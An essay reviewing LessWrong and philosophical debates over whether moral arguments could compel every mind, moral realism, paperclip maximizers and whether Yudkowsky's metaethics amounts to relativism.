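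To show how preferences could defeat the categorical imperative, the opponent described a mind that wants to make paperclips itself and wants every other agent to make magnets. It wouldn't will its own principle for everyone, but nothing it wants is inconsistent. The reader agreed that preferences can be like that, but said that the categorical imperative is a demand that you act on reasons, not a claim that everyone should do what you want to do. If you think you have a reason that makes no reference to your preferences, you must think that everyone else has it too. The mind in the example seems able to avoid this requirement, because it can want paperclips without thinking that it has any reason of that kind. A Kantian could respond that a being with no such reasons doesn't really act, and the reader did say that Kant's requirement applies only to minds capable of action. But then the argument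 depends on a demanding idea of what it takes to act.

The opponent also complained that the categorical imperative offers neither reward nor punishment. The reader conceded that Kant had struggled with incentive and returned to it in much of his later work. Kant's answer, very roughly, was that the rational way to pursue happiness is to do so in a way that makes you deserve it, and you can deserve it only by being morally good. The reader admitted that this sounds unconvincing in summary.

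A commenter in another LessWrong discussion made a related distinction between accepting a statement as true and being moved by it. "If you drink-drive, you could kill someone" usually persuades people because they don't like killing people. A driver who believed it but had no objection to killing could drive drunk without being wrong about any fact. Kantians think such a driver would still be making a mistake in reasoning.

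### Chappell and Shulman on being "fully reasonable"

The 2013 opponent also complained that the definition simply chose which minds had to agree. You can draw the line anywhere from including the shouting tape recorder to including only your own brain, and your choice determines which arguments count as universally compelling. Carl Shulman, later known for his research on AI risk, had made a similar complaint against Chappell in August 2008.

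Chappell had argued, using the example of two people who disagree about abortion, that Yudkowsky's theory left no room for moral disagreement. He favoured the view that moral words refer to objective norms that any fully reasonable agent would share. Shulman asked him to consider a superintelligent pencil maximizer with a superhuman understanding of human ethics and philosophy. If Chappell would not call it reasonable because it lacked his moral axioms, Shulman argued, he had only moved the problem from moral words to the word "reasonable". Everyone who was fully reasonable in Chappell's sense would share the norms, but Shulman saw no compelling motive to adopt that sense, except that it belonged to Chappell, his culture or his species.

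Chappell answered that he was taking "fully reasonable" as a primitive notion, one that we understand but can't analyse into others, rather than defining it. He hypothesised that it entails a certain set of moral norms. These were probably not his own norms, since he was presumably not fully reasonable himself, but they were what he was aiming for, even when he failed to grasp them. This deals with part of Shulman's complaint, because Chappell expected to be wrong about some of what is reasonable, whereas someone who defined reasonableness as agreement with himself could never discover that he had been unreasonable.

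Chappell then questioned Shulman's description of the pencil maximizer. To call it "superintelligent" and credit it with "superhuman understanding" is already to evaluate it, he said, and he thought that being reasonable is part of being intelligent. Perhaps Shulman meant only that the machine was instrumentally rational, or good at choosing means to whatever ends it has, and that it updated its beliefs perfectly by Bayes's rule. Such a machine could still have "completely wacky priors". It might be a counterinductivist, for example, which expects the future to be unlike the past. Chappell took it as given that this is unreasonable, and concluded that there must be norms of good thinking besides instrumental rationality and correct updating. Philosophers call rationality substantive when it also requires reasonable starting beliefs or ends, and Chappell's "fully reasonable" is rationality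 of this kind. Asked what grounds such norms, he said that there are "brute, unanalysable facts about what's reasonable". He thought that explanation had to stop somewhere, and he didn't see that any alternative theory did better.

Shulman could have avoided the loaded word. In another argument about whether machines would come to share our morality, a LessWrong participant described intelligent agents as algorithms that can hit small targets in large search spaces. A pencil maximizer might be very good at that. Chappell could refuse to call it intelligent, but it would be just as good at discovering new physics and turning forests into pencils.

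This matters more to an engineer than to a philosopher. If Chappell is right that a fully reasonable machine would have good ends, then anyone building one has to get its ends right as part of making it reasonable, just as they have to get its priors right. The restricted claim about rational minds may be true, but it doesn't let the builder supply the intelligence and leave the machine to work out the morality, which is the shortcut Yudkowsky was warning against.

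### From priors to ends

Chappell argues by analogy that if priors can be unreasonable even when a mind updates on them without error, perhaps ends can be unreasonable even when a mind pursues them efficiently. The example of the barrel of red and white balls makes the claim about priors hard to deny, because a mind that learns backwards, expecting white after red, still obeys Bayes's rule.

The two cases do seem to differ, because bad priors make a mind worse at getting whatever it wants. Suppose nine balls in ten are red, the rest are white, and we put each ball back after drawing it. After a hundred draws, ninety of them red, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 91/102, or about 89 per cent, that the next ball is red. The backward learner gives 11/102, or about 11 per cent, so it will bet on white at even odds and lose nine times in ten. If it wanted money to buy pencils, it will end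 up with fewer pencils. A pencil maximizer with sensible priors gets plenty of pencils, so we can't criticise it, as we can the backward learner, for failing at what it is trying to do.

Chappell could reply that the backward learner doesn't see itself as failing, because after losing a hundred bets it is more confident than ever of winning the next one. We think it is foolish because we expect the next hundred draws to resemble the last hundred, and this expectation is part of a prior. Our judgement doesn't depend on the losses, either. A mind could have beliefs that matched ours on every observation so far, yet be certain that from tomorrow all red balls will come out white. It would have won and lost the same bets as we have, but we would still call it unreasonable today.

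In a much later online debate, someone who believed that all reasons depend on goals admitted that the comparison with belief was "a highly effective reply". He answered that a "reasonable" belief is one that serves the goal of tracking reality, and that this goal is so widely shared that it feels unconditional. This explains why even a pencil maximizer has reason to care about its priors but no similar reason to care about people. But wanting accurate beliefs doesn't settle which prior will turn out to be accurate. We and the mind that expects white balls tomorrow both want accurate beliefs, and we each think our own prior will lead to them.

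So the comparison succeeds as a defence. Anyone who calls the backward learner unreasonable, and means more than that they dislike it, can't dismiss norms on ends just because nobody can derive them from something more basic. But this doesn't show that such norms exist. We might have to accept a brute fact about priors because we can't think without some prior, and Chappell gave no comparable reason to accept one about pencils. He needs the further judgement that caring only about pencils is unreasonable. People who already feel this will hardly need the comparison, and Shulman would ask again whose judgement it is.

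The case for substantive rational requirements on belief is also less secure than the comparison suggests. Titelbaum remarks that philosophers rarely argue for such requirements, though they have long argued for them on action. Chappell didn't argue for his either. He called it a datum that the counterinductivist is unreasonable. Most people will grant that, but he also needs a second datum, about ends, which many fewer will grant.

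### What counts as a mind

Some objectors thought the problem was the word "mind" rather than "rational". Vassar and Goetz, for example, wanted to reserve "mind" for something that controls an agent with goals in the real world. A later commenter argued that once Yudkowsky switches to the physical perspective, he is no longer talking exclusively about minds, let alone rational ones, so nothing relevant follows. But this commenter overlooks that a rational mind is also a physical system, which a builder can still tamper with. We just can't tell from the physical perspective whether the mind remains rational afterwards.

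The same question came up in the 2013 discussion. One participant gave the example of a program that only prints the number 3, and said no argument could convince it that force-feeding chickens is immoral. The reader who had studied Kant replied that something that can't connect premises with conclusions can't reasonably be called a mind. The first participant thought this was too strict a requirement. To follow an argument, a system needs a model of the world, a way to weigh new claims against old beliefs, and rules of inference that it either has from the start or can learn. He saw no sign that sentience requires all of these, and he doubted that every possible mind would have them.

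The reader then gave up the claim about all minds. He said it would be enough if a moral argument compelled every mind whose behaviour we can judge morally, even if these were a tiny fraction of all minds. This seems reasonable, since we don't judge calculators morally, and a morality that applied to every agent would be universal enough for most purposes.

However, none of these restrictions excludes the paperclip maximizer. It has goals in the real world, as Goetz required, can follow an argument as well as anyone, and acts deliberately and on a large scale. Narrowing the word "mind" excludes the tape recorder and the one-line program, but those were never the cases that worried people. Excluding the maximizer too would require a notion of rationality like Chappell's, on which having the wrong ends is itself a failure of reason.

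### The minds that people will build

Goetz also argued that survival and competition would narrow the range of minds. Another commenter in the June thread compared minds to particles drifting through a space, with some ethical systems acting as attractors. On this view, the "right" decision would be whichever best promoted persistence and growth. The commenter cautioned that the result might not be good for humanity.

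Roko was more hopeful. He thought of ethics as a way of organising a group of agents so that the whole group performs as well as possible. He argued that an AI that murdered people at random would lose the benefit of having them around, and would be less successful than one that didn't. Prase asked how Roko knew what would benefit an AI, and suggested that a machine might benefit from human extinction, as most species on Earth would. Another commenter, apparently IL, objected that "optimal" was just another word for "good", and that an AI could equally regard more paperclips as optimal. Roko thought these were good objections and promised to answer them on his own blog. His argument gives a machine a reason to cooperate with people only while they are useful to it, which is a weak basis for morality if the machine is much more capable than they are.

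The commenter Unknown argued instead from how the machine would be built. Its builders would imitate the human mind and choose the machine's assumptions themselves, so he expected them to find its conclusions acceptable too, even if it reasoned better than they did. The possibility of a mind that no argument could persuade would then be interesting but unimportant.

This is a fair point about likelihood, but anyone who makes it concedes what Yudkowsky was trying to establish, since the machine would share our morality only because somebody had built it to. They must also assume that the builders know which of their own assumptions matter and can put them into the machine correctly. Richard Hollerith, whom Yudkowsky had tentatively listed among those who hoped a free AI would find virtue by itself, replied that he thought it foolish to launch an AI and expect it to work out morality afterwards.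 The creators "cannot escape the need to make a real moral choice", he wrote. Telling the machine to follow people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had considered more arguments, would still be choosing one goal over others. Hollerith wanted the goal to be completely clear to the people who set it. Roko doubted that anyone was in a position to set one, because human beings are so confused about morality.

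The later commenter who brought modern machine learning into the discussion accepted that no argument compels every possible mind, but thought this might not matter for the machines people want to make. He expected any generally capable machine to need an accurate model of the world, and transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, already have one to some extent.

He expected such machines to know what values humans tend to have without automatically sharing them. He argued that we judge every argument by the values we already hold. If we picture our values as an arrow, and score other sets of values by how closely their arrows point the same way, none can score higher than our own. An argument that other values are better will therefore always fail by the listener's own standard. He thought you could still change a mind's values by other means, such as reprogramming,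 or find enough common ground for temporary cooperation.

The picture fits a paperclip maximizer better than people, who are often unsure what they value and sometimes wish they cared about different things. An argument can appeal to that wish. But if a machine has no such doubts and its values differ from ours, its excellent model of the world will let it understand our moral arguments accurately, and it may use that understanding only to predict what we will do.

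## The realist reply that a moral truth need not persuade everyone

A machine that understands our moral arguments and ignores them is a problem for the people who built it, but it isn't obviously evidence against moral realism. If moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, they don't depend on a paperclip maximizer's. In June 2008, Roko suggested that a sufficiently capable AI could discover moral truths that people had missed. A month later he defended a more cautious claim, that there could be a true morality even if some minds would never follow it. That claim could be correct even if no AI ever discovers a moral truth that people have missed.

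### Whether an AI could discover what is right

In the thread under *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Roko proposed that an AI should study human moral opinions and work out who is correct. He reasoned that if ethical questions have objective answers, or if there is at least some "canonically superior" way to live or to run a society, people's limited minds will grasp only a poor approximation to it. An AI might get closer, he thought, unless its makers were so afraid of it that they constrained it too tightly.

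For the same reason, Roko opposed building an AI as a utility maximizer, an agent that scores every outcome by a formula and chooses whatever it expects to score highest. Because the formula never changes, he thought such an agent could never change its mind about any ethical question. A later commenter objected that this treats every ethical value as a terminal value. The objection is fair, since an agent that values people's health can still learn that bleeding patients doesn't help them. But it can't learn that health was the wrong thing to value, and Roko wanted an AI that could make that kind of discovery.

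Yudkowsky asked Roko where the code behind such a judgement would come from and told him to restate the proposal without the word "correct". Roko replied that if we already knew what the code was, the AI wouldn't be smarter than a human. The commenter Unknown supported Roko with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Unknown argued that its programmers couldn't understand its moves, yet nobody thinks there was a ghost inside it.

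The example supports Yudkowsky more than Roko. Deep Blue's programmers could let the machine choose its moves because they knew exactly what counts as checkmate and had programmed it in. Roko had no comparable test for being right about ethics, and he needed one to avoid relying on the word "correct". He came close to making this point himself when someone in the thread suggested deriving morality from game theory. He replied that you can learn from game theory how to do something, but not what you should do. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, betrayal is the best strategy only if you have already decided that you want a short sentence.

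The commenter Unknown thought the brain already contains a test for moral truth. He said the brain applies the same general pattern for correctness to both multiplication and murder, though he granted that a mind doesn't have to work this way.

The slip exposes a weakness in the argument. Presumably 49 seemed correct to Unknown when he typed it. It was wrong because six rows of seven things contain 42, as anyone can check by counting. Even if the brain uses a single feeling of correctness for sums and morals, that doesn't give us a similar way to check moral claims.

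Prase doubted that the machine could do more than process what people had given it. He said the easiest way to decide whose moral opinion is correct would be to count opinions and declare the majority right. A cleverer machine could look for inconsistencies and might revise its own procedure, but its input would still determine the result.

Stated so generally, Prase's argument would also rule out discoveries in astronomy. A machine's conclusions about Mars depend on its input too, but two machines with different initial guesses about the planet's orbit can correct them by watching Mars. Prase also needs the claim that ethics offers nothing similar to observe. He didn't argue for it, but Roko's proposal makes it look plausible, because the only data Roko mentioned were human opinions, from which a machine could learn what people think is right. Another commenter thought a very powerful AI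 could infer human morality from our biology and evolutionary past, but added that this morality wouldn't apply to the AI, since it isn't human. Some readers were terrified by the idea of a machine that worked out from history which morality people had really lived by, rather than the one they professed, and then put it into practice.

In a more recent online debate, a moral realist gave a better reason for sharing Roko's hope. He argued that a machine with general intelligence would reason well about ethics, just as we would expect it to reason well about black holes. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, he said, yet we used our general intelligence to work out that some attitudes are irrational, such as that of the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday.

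If there are moral truths, this is a good reason to expect a capable AI to find some of them. It is a weaker reason to think they exist, because a machine could become skilled at moral reasoning just by learning how people do it. It also leaves open what the machine would do with the truths it found. In a comment on *The Meaning of Right*, Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he meant arguments that would move us to act, or arguments that would only get us to agree that an act is "moral". People sometimes agree that an act is moral and still don't do it. Anyone who relies on an AI to discover virtue and then practise it needs arguments that would move the machine to act.

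### A truth that some minds never accept

In a comment under *The Meaning of Right*, Roko disagreed with Yudkowsky's statement that no moral argument could persuade every possible mind. Another reader asked whether he expected to persuade a paperclip maximizer. Roko replied that he believed there was a canonical system of values, but that some minds are not rational and can't be persuaded to follow it. He said he should have called Yudkowsky's claim trivially true but beside the point.

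A reader called Allan took a similar position but didn't call the paperclip maximizer irrational. He thought there could be an objective foundation for morality, but didn't expect to persuade a paperclip maximizer of it. Yudkowsky replied that this amounted to picking one standard of conduct, calling it "should", and saying that any mind with a different standard was choosing on some basis other than morality. In Yudkowsky's own theory, moral claims could be true and murder would stay wrong even if a pill made him want to commit it. He asked in what further sense Allan's morality was objective if it didn't persuade the paperclip maximizer.

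Allan answered that if there were an objective morality, only some possible minds could discover it or be persuaded of it, as is presumably true of any objective fact. This answers the maximizer example, because if some possible mind will always deny that the Earth is round, the existence of a mind that always denies that murder is wrong doesn't show that morality isn't objective. Yudkowsky had himself argued in June that objectivity can't depend on persuading every mind, so he could hardly object. But he had also asked what the word "objective" would add to his own theory, and Allan didn't say.

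Later that summer, Roko summarized Yudkowsky's argument as he understood it. In this argument, a moral theory is objectively right only if every Turing machine outputs "yes, I agree" when given the theory. Since there is a Turing machine that outputs "I disagree" whatever you give it, no moral theory is objectively right. Roko rejected this definition of "objectively right". Another commenter in the same thread made the point more simply, saying that we judge minds by standards, not the reverse, and that a broken calculator doesn't disprove mathematics.

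Yudkowsky probably never held the definition Roko attributed to him. He was asking which standards a realist would use, and why those. Roko proposed valuing for their own sake the things that nearly all agents would want as means to their ends. He thought creativity was one of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that nearly all agents also find it useful to travel, so anyone who followed the proposal would drive around without a destination. He agreed that "how many agents want this?" has a definite answer if stated precisely. But so does "how much health is there here?", and a paperclip maximizer needn't care about either.

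After thinking about this for a long time, Roko conceded most of it. He accepted that finding a system of values compelling because it is universal is itself only a preference, which somebody else can reject. He called objective morality "nonsense", but thought he could probably rescue the idea of a canonical set of values.

A later reader of *The Meaning of Right* proposed instead that we should do whatever is rationally preferable. He thought we bring norms of reasoning to moral philosophy that don't presuppose any moral view, and can use them to settle moral questions. Morality would then be objective in a sense that Yudkowsky's theory doesn't provide, because the paperclip maximizer would be making a mistake. But the norms would have to rule out the maximizer's ends without assuming anything about ends, and Chappell had to appeal to brute facts at this point in his argument about "fully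 reasonable" agents.

### The comparison with mathematics and science

In November 2013 Chris Hallquist, a LessWrong contributor, wrote a post on the same idea as Allan's one-sentence remark about objective facts. He had noticed that readers took the June argument as a threat to morality in particular. One reader mostly accepted the argument but still wished there were universally compelling moral arguments, and was astonished when Hallquist said there were none in mathematics or science either. Someone else had heard people cite the June argument as a decisive refutation of moral realism.

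For mathematics, Hallquist described minds that reject modus ponens, the rule that lets you infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A". He borrowed the case from an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll. Suppose a man accepts that if it is raining the match is off, and that it is raining, but won't accept that the match is off. He might grant a further premise, that if those two claims are true then the match is off, and still not draw the conclusion. You can add another premise linking all of these to the conclusion, and he can do the same again. However many premises he accepts, he still has to infer the conclusion from them, and adding more premises can't replace that step.

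For science, Hallquist mentioned minds that learn backwards or learn nothing, like those in the barrel example. He also imagined a mind that copes well with ordinary life but would believe the Earth is young no matter what evidence it saw. It used to disturb him that some creationists might be like this. Whether any are is an empirical question, but such a mind is certainly possible, and nobody infers that there is no truth about the age of the Earth. Hallquist concluded that the lack of universally compelling arguments is no reason to deny that there is a truth about morality either.

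Hallquist was right, and his point defeats the refutation that people had been citing. Anyone who uses the paperclip maximizer against moral realism must explain how it differs from the incurable creationist. But his argument doesn't support realism. Some possible minds could never be persuaded of astrology either, and astrology is false for other reasons. A commenter who made a similar defence of universal arguments under *No Universally Compelling Arguments* acknowledged that moral realism could still be false for other reasons.

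A sceptic in Hallquist's thread questioned the scope of the defence, saying it was totally unclear how anyone ought to revise moral beliefs in light of evidence. A moral realist replied that if you learn a child is hiding in a barrel, you should become much more confident that you shouldn't use the barrel for target practice. He admitted that this takes for granted that harming children is wrong, but revising a factual belief also takes other factual beliefs for granted.

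The sceptic asked whether the realist was arguing that his moral beliefs must be objective and true because they, like induction and logic, have no foundation. The realist said he was only answering an objection. The sceptic complained that the same answer would protect any belief. The realist disagreed, because most beliefs are less central to his picture of the world, and few inferences seem as obvious to him as some moral ones. This is a sensible reason for him not to give up his moral beliefs without a strong argument, but it would be less useful against somebody who found the opposite beliefs just as obvious.

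### Whether false moral beliefs cost anything

Other commenters accepted that no argument persuades literally every mind, but proposed another difference between morality and science. One said that all sufficiently sane and intelligent minds would eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics, at least as good approximations, but that a sane and intelligent paperclip maximizer would never come to value life or justice. After reading the first replies, Hallquist wondered whether people objected less to the absence of universally compelling arguments than to the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence.

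The contrast depends on what "sane" means. One reader suspected that it only meant agreeing with us, which he compared to denying that something has a mind because it doesn't find ice cream delicious. Another defined a sane mind as one that tends to draw true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. This definition avoids the circularity, but we would have to know whether there are moral truths before we could say whether a sane mind would reach them. A third proposed counting any mind as sane if it is effective enough to threaten his values, which he admitted would include the flu virus as well as the paperclip maximizer.

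Effectiveness seems relevant, because false factual beliefs often have consequences. One commenter imagined a mind that doesn't want to die, believes that a drink will kill it, and concludes that it should have the drink. A mind that reasoned this way wouldn't survive long. He thought that all minds able to function in a moderately complex world might accept certain mathematical arguments, but he didn't see how to reach any interesting conclusions about morality in the same way.

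A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* had drawn a similar contrast between morality and arithmetic. Suppose magic rewrote everyone's brain and all our records overnight, so that we approved of things we now condemn. Our present moral standard would still exist in the abstract, but nobody could consult it or discover that we had changed. If the magic instead made us believe that 2 + 2 = 5, we would soon discover the error because our bridges would fall down.

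This difference is real, but it concerns how we discover our errors, and there can be errors that nobody ever discovers. Hallquist's creationist can still build good bridges. Another participant pointed out that people often benefit from ignoring a sound argument, for instance when their popularity depends on a claim it refutes. A fallen bridge is a penalty only because we wanted to cross the river. The paperclip maximizer also has reason to get its engineering right, but if it is wrong about murder, it loses nothing as a result.

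A realist can therefore deny that moral truths must come with penalties, but he still has to explain how we could tell that our moral beliefs were mistaken. The creationist's belief about the age of the Earth conflicts with geology that we can test in other ways. We mostly test moral beliefs against other moral beliefs, as with the child in the barrel, and after the magic those beliefs would all agree.

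Roko later mentioned other marks of a fact, including whether aliens would also believe it and whether someone who had never communicated with you could discover it. These are better tests than universal persuasion, because they allow for stubborn and defective minds. Mathematics and physics would probably pass, since we would expect alien astronomers to know about prime numbers and gravity. It is much harder to say whether they would have discovered that one ought to be kind to strangers. A realist has to either claim that they would have, which is a substantial claim about aliens, or explain why moral truths are so much harder to find.

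### Ord's appeal to the survey of philosophers

By early 2010, many LessWrong posts assumed that moral realism was false. Toby Ord objected in a comment that Roko quoted at the start of his post *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. Ord cited the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 56.3 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. He thought non-experts were clearly overconfident in giving almost no probability to a view that most experts favoured, though he didn't say that the majority must be right.

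The survey, from November 2009, covered 30 questions and 931 philosophers from 99 departments (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). The 2020 follow-up covered 100 questions and 1,785 English-speaking philosophers (Bourget and Chalmers, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*). *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* (Carini) reports the new figures as 62 per cent for realism and 26 per cent for anti-realism. The increase may not mean that philosophers changed their minds, because the second survey drew on a wider population.

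Religion doesn't explain the realist majority, since Carini also reports that 59 per cent of the atheists were moral realists. Philosophers also don't call everything objective. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, only about 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the meaning of life is objective, while 33 per cent favoured the view that it is subjective.

Roko replied to Ord that most of these realists believed something much weaker than the view LessWrong dismissed, which he called strong moral realism. On that stronger view, all or almost all beings with enough computing power and an accurate picture of the world would agree on what state the universe should be in, and would help to bring it about. Roko had once partly believed this himself. He thought most philosophers who call themselves realists mean only that there are moral "facts" in some sense, and expect to observe nothing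 that an anti-realist wouldn't. If he was right, the survey is no reason to hope that a capable AI will turn out to be good. The weaker realism is close to what he and Allan had defended in July 2008, when they said that a morality could be true without persuading every mind.

Yudkowsky thought that "realism" was ambiguous. It could mean that moral statements answer a well-formed question and can be true or false, which he believed. It could also mean that morality consists of ineffable stuff that compels all agents to obey and could have made murder right, which he thought absurd. The survey asked respondents only to choose between moral realism and anti-realism, so those who chose realism may hold quite different views. A later LessWrong commenter considered the term mostly useless for this reason, and compared asking whether morality is subjective or objective to asking the same about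 the rules of baseball. Another, who had studied how ordinary people interpret such questions, agreed that philosophers' interpretations must vary too, but doubted that they vary enough to make most of the realists' views unobjectionable.

Ord had also observed that realism goes naturally with the idea that the true morality is simple, because we generally prefer simpler theories. Yudkowsky answered that this preference applies to theories about the causes of physical events. He thought moral truths were more like mathematical ones, and although we may find simple axioms more attractive in mathematics, that is no reason to think they are the true ones. His answer weakens the case for a simple morality, but not Ord's complaint about overconfidence.

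The survey gives someone with no settled opinion a good reason to take realism seriously, since most respondents had presumably met the usual objections to it and a majority were unconvinced. People who are already sure that realism is indefensible can instead conclude, as one LessWrong commenter did, that the number of moral realists is a sign that something is wrong with academic philosophy.

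## The charge that the theory is relativism

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky tried to say what question a moral statement answers. Many readers liked his account of how the word "right" works. But the standard he described seemed to be merely his own, or merely human, so they thought the account was a form of relativism, which he repeatedly denied.

### Where the theory starts

Suppose a train is about to hit a child on the tracks, and flipping a switch would stop it. If it is right to flip the switch, it is also right to pull a string that flips it, and to press a button that pulls the string. Rightness passes backwards from an outcome to the acts that cause it. Yudkowsky remarked that even when he was trying to question everything about morality, he had never thought to question this.

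If we ask why we should press the button, the answer is that it pulls the string, which flips the switch, which saves the child's life. We can then ask why the child should live. Answering that the child might grow up to be a great scientist invites the same question again. A general rule that children should live doesn't help either, because we can ask where the rule came from.

Yudkowsky suggested looking at how a planning program works. It searches forward from its available actions, marking every situation it could reach, and backward from its goal, marking every situation that leads there. When the two sets of marks meet, the program has a plan. In a program built to save children's lives, "should" would stand for "leads to the child living". The program would contain no further reason why the child should live, because its backward search starts from that goal.

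A commenter whom Yudkowsky's reply calls only "Toby", almost certainly Toby Ord, objected to this part of the theory. He imagined that the only way to press the button is to shoot someone who will fall on it. If the shooting is impermissible, then saving the child is not, all things considered, something we should do, so it has no rightness to pass back to the actions that lead to it. Ord argued that we have to evaluate the whole course of action first. He preferred to look forward, compare the available paths and choose the best, as the philosopher Fred Feldman does.

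Yudkowsky answered that wrongness flows backward from the shooting and outweighs the rightness that flows from the button. Ord replied that goodness and badness add up like this but rightness and wrongness don't, and that once we are adding goodness, we can total it along each path without working in reverse. Ord seems to be correct, though his correction changes the theory little. If the child's life counts for +1 and the shooting for −2, that path scores −1, which is worse than the zero for doing nothing. A machine that passes back scores instead of a simple mark would get this right. The charge of relativism is a separate matter, because it concerns where the scores come from.

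### One very large computation

People care about much more than one child. Yudkowsky thought the human "should" stands for an enormous computation that depends on whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and so on. The computation also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so our present moral opinions only approximate it. Nobody can write it out, although we all use it every day.

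Yudkowsky didn't think this made rightness imaginary. He described a mind that automatically sees the remainder when you divide a number of objects by five. To this mind, a group of 17 looks "remainder-2-ish", since 17 is three fives and two left over. The remainder is 2, and anyone who says it is 3 is wrong, even though the remainder isn't an extra physical property of the objects, like an electric charge.

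The example shows that a property can depend on a computation and still be objective, but not which computation to use. Other creatures might see remainders after division by seven, so that the same 17 objects looked remainder-3-ish to them. Neither group would be mistaken, and if they argued about whether the "real" remainder was 2 or 3, they would be talking about different things. Yudkowsky's critics suspected that his theory implied the same about moral arguments.

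To explain which computation he meant, Yudkowsky compared two ways of using the word "sexy". We can treat it as a function of both the admirer and the person admired, in which case we need to know the admirer's tastes to apply it. Or we can fix one set of tastes, call it something like Sexiness_20934, and apply it to anybody, regardless of who is judging. Yudkowsky said that "right" works like Sexiness_20934, in that its only input is the act being judged.

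A simple relativist thinks that "right" means V(j, a), the verdict that the values of judge j give on act a, so we can't say whether an act is right until we know who is judging. Yudkowsky instead fixes the judge as j₀, which stands for his values as they are now, including the arguments that would sway him. When he says "right", he means R, where R(a) = V(j₀, a). One reader compared R to a closure, which in programming is a function that carries along a value from the place where it was defined, and concluded that R was still just one's own subjective morality.

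### The pill

Yudkowsky's main example was a pill that makes him want to kill people. Let j₁ stand for his values after he takes it. V(j₁, killing) is "right", so on the simple relativist's account, killing would become right for him once he swallowed the pill. R(killing) is still "wrong", because R depends on whether anyone died and whether people are happy, not on his new values. He said he might well kill people in that situation, but something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

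When he considers the pill, he describes an imagined future in the language he speaks now. If we all decided to call a horse's tail a leg, horses would still have four legs in today's sense of the word. Similarly, a pill that changes what he approves of, or even what he means by "right", can't change whether the killings are right in the sense he uses now.

This is a clear advantage over the idea that right means whatever people approve of. On that view, you could make any atrocity right by drugging or persuading the population to approve of it. For the same reason, Yudkowsky rejected the rule that we should obey our intuitions. He imagined a man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition. Yudkowsky would reply that the man has only reported an intuition and needs an ordinary moral argument, such as one about whether the marriage hurts anyone. R has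 no clause that makes an act wrong because somebody feels disgusted by it.

But the definition of R refers to a particular judge, even though R itself takes only an act. After the pill, the man can define R′(a) = V(j₁, a) in the same way. He can then say that killing is right, meaning R′, and that it would still be right if someone gave him an antidote.

### Morality_8472 and Morality_11283

Several commenters accepted that R gives definite answers and asked what was special about it. Andy Wood agreed with Yudkowsky about the value of happiness and human life, but didn't see how someone with other values was wrong in any sense beyond disagreeing with him. Another commenter, apparently Roko, wrote a rival function, "God's_big_computation", which gives points for submission, the conquest of heathens and the oppression of women. He said Yudkowsky had replaced the problem of deciding which acts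 are right with the equivalent problem of deciding which computation to follow.

Allan argued that Yudkowsky had come up with another kind of relativism. If Yudkowsky's function is called Morality_8472, then whether an act is right according to Morality_8472 is a matter of objective fact, but so is whether it is right according to Morality_11283. Allan asked why we should choose one over the other. He thought it "hardly helpful" to answer that Morality_8472 is correct according to Morality_8472.

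Yudkowsky replied that Allan had just used the word "should". He asked what the word meant if it didn't mean Morality_8472 or some other Morality_X, and how Allan expected to choose between moralities without having one to start with.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to choose a morality from a position outside all of them. If "should" in Allan's question has its Morality_8472 sense, then presumably we should choose Morality_8472, and likewise for Morality_11283. If it refers to some higher standard, we can ask why we should follow that standard. Moral realists have the same difficulty. Yudkowsky imagined a great light in the sky that tells us pain is better than happiness and sends us out to kill babies. Even if it existed, we would still have to decide whether to obey it.

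Yudkowsky also thought that people who claim to have no starting point usually have one. Even in his sceptical years, when he thought he knew nothing about morality, he would have denied that morality was just "Do whatever Emperor Ming says", and to do so he needed some idea of what morality is.

However, none of this shows that Allan was wrong to call the theory relativism. A follower of Morality_11283 can give the same reply, and it will be just as good. The relativist expects this, because he thinks each standard approves of itself and nothing outside the standards decides between them. Yudkowsky's answer should reassure someone who worries that he has no right to keep caring about children until he finds a neutral reason to. But if someone hoped that Morality_8472 was better than its rivals in a way that didn't depend on Morality_8472, the answer only explains why it isn't.

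Other readers made the same complaint with more concrete examples. One said the argument sounded too good to be true, since it would work equally well for a psychopath who greatly enjoys killing. A later reader asked what we should say if the Nazis had been completely right by their own function. He wanted to call their function inferior to ours, not merely different, but admitted he had only vague ideas about what standard would make it so. Yudkowsky could say it is inferior because it approves of murdering innocent people, which is a good moral criticism but one that comes from our function.

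The commenter Unknown argued that Yudkowsky's computation was very unlikely to be exactly the same as anyone else's, so Yudkowsky's morality was immoral by everyone else's standards. If Yudkowsky was morally obliged to build an AI that followed his morality, then everyone else was morally obliged to stop him. Yudkowsky answered that he could be nice in defiance of morality if he had to be, but then conceded that this meant he disagreed with Unknown about what he was obliged to do. He added that a morality more complicated than a paperclip maximizer's needn't oblige whoever holds it to take over the world. Another reader pointed out that an AI whose morality differed from his own by one per cent would be vastly better than no such AI, or than a paperclip maximizer.

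The commenter Unknown then apparently wondered whether the computation might give the same result for every human being. Yudkowsky hoped for something close to this, at least among people with intact brains, because they share an evolved psychology. If three people find a pie, he said, dividing it into thirds will occur to all of them. But he didn't make fairness depend on their agreement. If one of them is a psychopath who insists on the whole pie, it is still fair to give each person a third.

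One commenter thought the theory had the opposite fault. He imagined a stone tablet that lists the function's output for every possible situation. Whenever our own judgement conflicted with the tablet, we would have to follow the tablet. He concluded that Yudkowsky had rediscovered the idea that morality is the will of God and replaced God with a block of stone. This objection is compatible with Allan's, because a function's answers are fixed once we have picked it, and Allan was asking why we should pick that one.

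### Moore's open question

Yudkowsky thought his theory also answered a 1903 argument by the philosopher G. E. Moore about proposals to define "good" in other terms, such as "pleasant". If the two words meant the same, it would be silly to ask whether something pleasant is good, just as it is silly to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. But asking whether something pleasant is good seems sensible, which makes the question "open". Moore thought the same was true of every such definition, and concluded that goodness can't be defined.

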